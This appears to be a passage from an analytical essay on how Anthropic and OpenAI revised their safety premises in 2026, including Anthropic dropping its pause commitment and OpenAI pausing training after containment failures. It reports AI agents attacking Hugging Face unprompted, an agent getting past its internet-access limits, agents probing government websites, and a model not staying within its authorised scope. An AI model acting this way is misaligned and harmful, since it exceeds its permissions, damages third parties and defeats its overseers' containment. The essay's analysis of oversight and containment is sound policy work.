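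Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company didn't lower any of its existing safeguards.

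### Pressure on the people doing the measuring

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky wrote that he had led the policy's rewrite and had been pushing for it for about a year. He said Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that the company's models would cross the next important thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equivalent.

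This affected how people assessed the models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that no model had. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

The three-indicator rule described earlier doesn't account for this problem, because it rests on the assumption that whether an indicator misses its target doesn't depend on the consequences of a miss. If a miss will hurt the people who read the indicator, a stopping rule gives them a reason to misread it, and a harsher rule gives them a stronger reason. Anthropic could have reduced this pressure by having an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, or by requiring a review after a crossing and before any pause. Its new risk reports come fairly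 close to such a review, but the company can continue even if a report is alarming.

### Premise or rule

One reading of version 3.0 is that Anthropic revised its premise that clear test results would lead to collective action, after two and a half years of evidence suggested otherwise. The other is that the company loosened the rule because following it was about to become expensive.

The ambiguity of the tests only partly explains the change. Anthropic could have written clearer thresholds or found a more independent judge, and kept the pause. To justify removing the pause, the company also had to believe that pausing alone would do more harm than good because less careful competitors would carry on.

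That belief wasn't new, at least for Karnofsky. In 2023 he had helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies, and METR's first proposal suggested an escape clause for a developer whose competitors were rushing ahead. He wrote that he had never meant responsible companies to slow down alone. In his view, the poor outlook for regulation wasn't a recent discovery either. So the rule as most people understood it had contradicted the views of one of its main architects from the beginning, and he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the misunderstanding.

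The misunderstanding was useful to Anthropic. A commenter on Karnofsky's LessWrong post recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, in reply to complaints that the company was speeding up AI development after seeming to promise that it wouldn't. If the commenter's memory is accurate, the commitment had been reassuring critics for years before keeping it would have required the company to give anything up.

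Anthropic had also retreated earlier, from a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not fully defined ASL-4 when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the detailed warning signs Anthropic had also promised were missing.

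Critics and Anthropic largely agree that competition mattered. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming competitive pressure left a lot out but didn't seem wrong. They disagree about whether competition was a good enough reason. A company might drop the rule because it honestly believed that pausing alone would be useless or because it just didn't want to stop.

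On balance, the rule seems to have changed more than the premise. Karnofsky expected the rule to bind relatively soon, and argued that abandoning it then would send a much worse signal to other companies. This is a fair argument for changing the rule early and openly. But people want a stopping rule because they don't trust themselves or others to make the decision once it becomes hard, and version 3.0 returned that decision to the company's leaders.

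### From pausing to pacing

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, largely because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei thought a more capable group of agents, if equally badly aligned, could cause catastrophic damage.

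Amodei saw little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, so he didn't know what anyone would do with the extra time. By 2026 he thought that studying models had become very informative, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had previously relied on investing in safety while capabilities advanced at roughly the speed set by competition, and he no longer thought that was enough.

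He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace with government support, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its competitors did.

According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. This was mixed evidence for MIRI's newer premise that an international halt had become more plausible. The heads of leading companies were asking for a slower pace, and the White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, but neither the US nor the Chinese government had accepted a slowdown, let alone a halt.

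On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was still "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic's theory of change remained the same. Under that theory, a careful company at the front of the field would show that safe practices were possible, and competition for staff and customers would push other companies to copy them. Anthropic had therefore kept its main strategic premise through the loss of its stopping rule, the events of the summer and Amodei's change of mind about speed.

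In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve its security and the alignment of its models. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic had postponed a major training run, though no rule required it to. That counts against the view of outsiders, reported by Mowshowitz in February, that safety would no longer interfere much with Anthropic's business.

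A six-week delay is small compared with the acceleration that worried Amodei. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Even if all progress had stopped for the six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed, and smaller research projects did continue. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about the commercial cost, but the delay won't slow AI much unless other companies follow.

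The delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready to begin. The company had listed on the stock market on 19 November, eleven days before the essay, so a reputation for caution might have been useful to it. But Tech Trenches also found that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real rather than invented for publicity after the listing. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy the stock that afternoon anyway.

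Amodei also wanted legislation. One of his proposals would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. This is very close to Anthropic's 2023 commitment, but it would apply to every leading American company and the authorities would enforce it. The proposal fits Karnofsky's claim that the objection was to one company pausing alone, though Amodei also risked little by proposing a law that the president is unlikely to want. Such a law would deal with the competition, but the authorities would still have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, using tests that Anthropic had found ambiguous.

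Anthropic's voluntary steps are weaker than the laws it wants. It is testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to make the next one more capable, while the law would require about 60 to 90 days. Outside evaluators have started work, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that AI companies weren't giving them the full access an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property.

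### OpenAI's belief in containment

OpenAI had relied on the premise that the environments in which it trained and tested its agents would contain them, though it may rarely have needed to state this. Dewar's test shows how much depended on the premise. If it is false, a company testing whether an agent can break into computers may be letting it break into other people's computers.

A long record without a known escape is weaker evidence that a test environment is secure than it seems. Suppose an environment fails once in every 10,000 runs. A company that does 100 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, while one that does 10,000 has a 63% chance. The failure rate probably also rises as agents become more capable. If so, years of safe tests on weaker models are limited evidence about stronger ones, just as an airline's good years under regulation were limited evidence of how it would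 do after deregulation.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), together with reports by Axios, Reuters, the Associated Press and Press Trust of India, gives this sequence after the July attack:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold |
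| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Stopped a training run after an agent got past limits on its internet access |
| By 25 September | Said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September | Was reported to have shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

In August OpenAI changed its tactics, tightening its controls and then restarting on the assumption that better controls would contain the agents. This may have been reasonable, since companies that find a hole in their computer security normally repair it and carry on rather than conclude that security is impossible. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to accept the new controls quickly, because it began releasing a new flagship model six days after the restart.

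The September incident was harder to explain away because it came 23 days after the restart. Suppose OpenAI's managers had been 80% sure on 28 August that the new controls were adequate. If adequate controls had a 5% chance of failing within a month and inadequate ones had a 50% chance, the failure should have lowered the managers' confidence to about 29%.

OpenAI's response was much broader this time. It stopped evaluating its most capable models with tools, as well as training them. OpenAI would have had little reason to stop the tests if it still trusted its test environments, so during the pause it was acting as if the premise were false. The search account predicts roughly this order of events.

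Press reports differ about what prompted the wider pause. Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, linked it to the incident of 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. If the Associated Press is right, OpenAI may have been responding to political danger as much as to evidence about its controls, since any company whose agents had probed government websites would want to be seen to stop them.

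OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. This implies that good enough safeguards would contain the agents, so OpenAI hadn't given up the premise for good. It also left the judgement to itself, as Anthropic did with its January date.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra concerned whether the model could be trusted in customers' hands. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers would use it outside OpenAI's test environments, so the model itself had to be trustworthy, however securely OpenAI had contained it during training. Withholding it was expensive and sensible, but a company could do the same and still believe that it can safely train such models in private.

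OpenAI would revise the premise more clearly if it had to produce a safety case before each major training run, meaning a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for what its developers are about to do. In August the company could restart once it had repaired the known faults. Under a safety-case rule, it couldn't start the run until it had also shown why the next, more capable model wouldn't find an unknown fault. Amodei's proposed law has a weaker requirement, a risk assessment before a company begins to train a new frontier model.

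OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders check some of its work. Sam Altman backed Amodei's first essay and promised to give evaluators access like an employee's, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If they get that access, they could judge whether the company's confidence in its safeguards is justified before it restarts a run. Their careers don't depend on the answer, but they will still rely on what the company shows them.

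UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Someone sure they could contain an agent of any ability would have less reason to want such a limit. The proposal may therefore mean that OpenAI's leaders now doubt containment can keep up with capability, which would be a larger revision than any of the pauses. It may also have been a quick reply to a competitor getting a lot of attention that day. A limit on future superintelligence does not constrain OpenAI until its models come close to it, just as Anthropic's promise to pause constrained Anthropic little until its models approached the thresholds.
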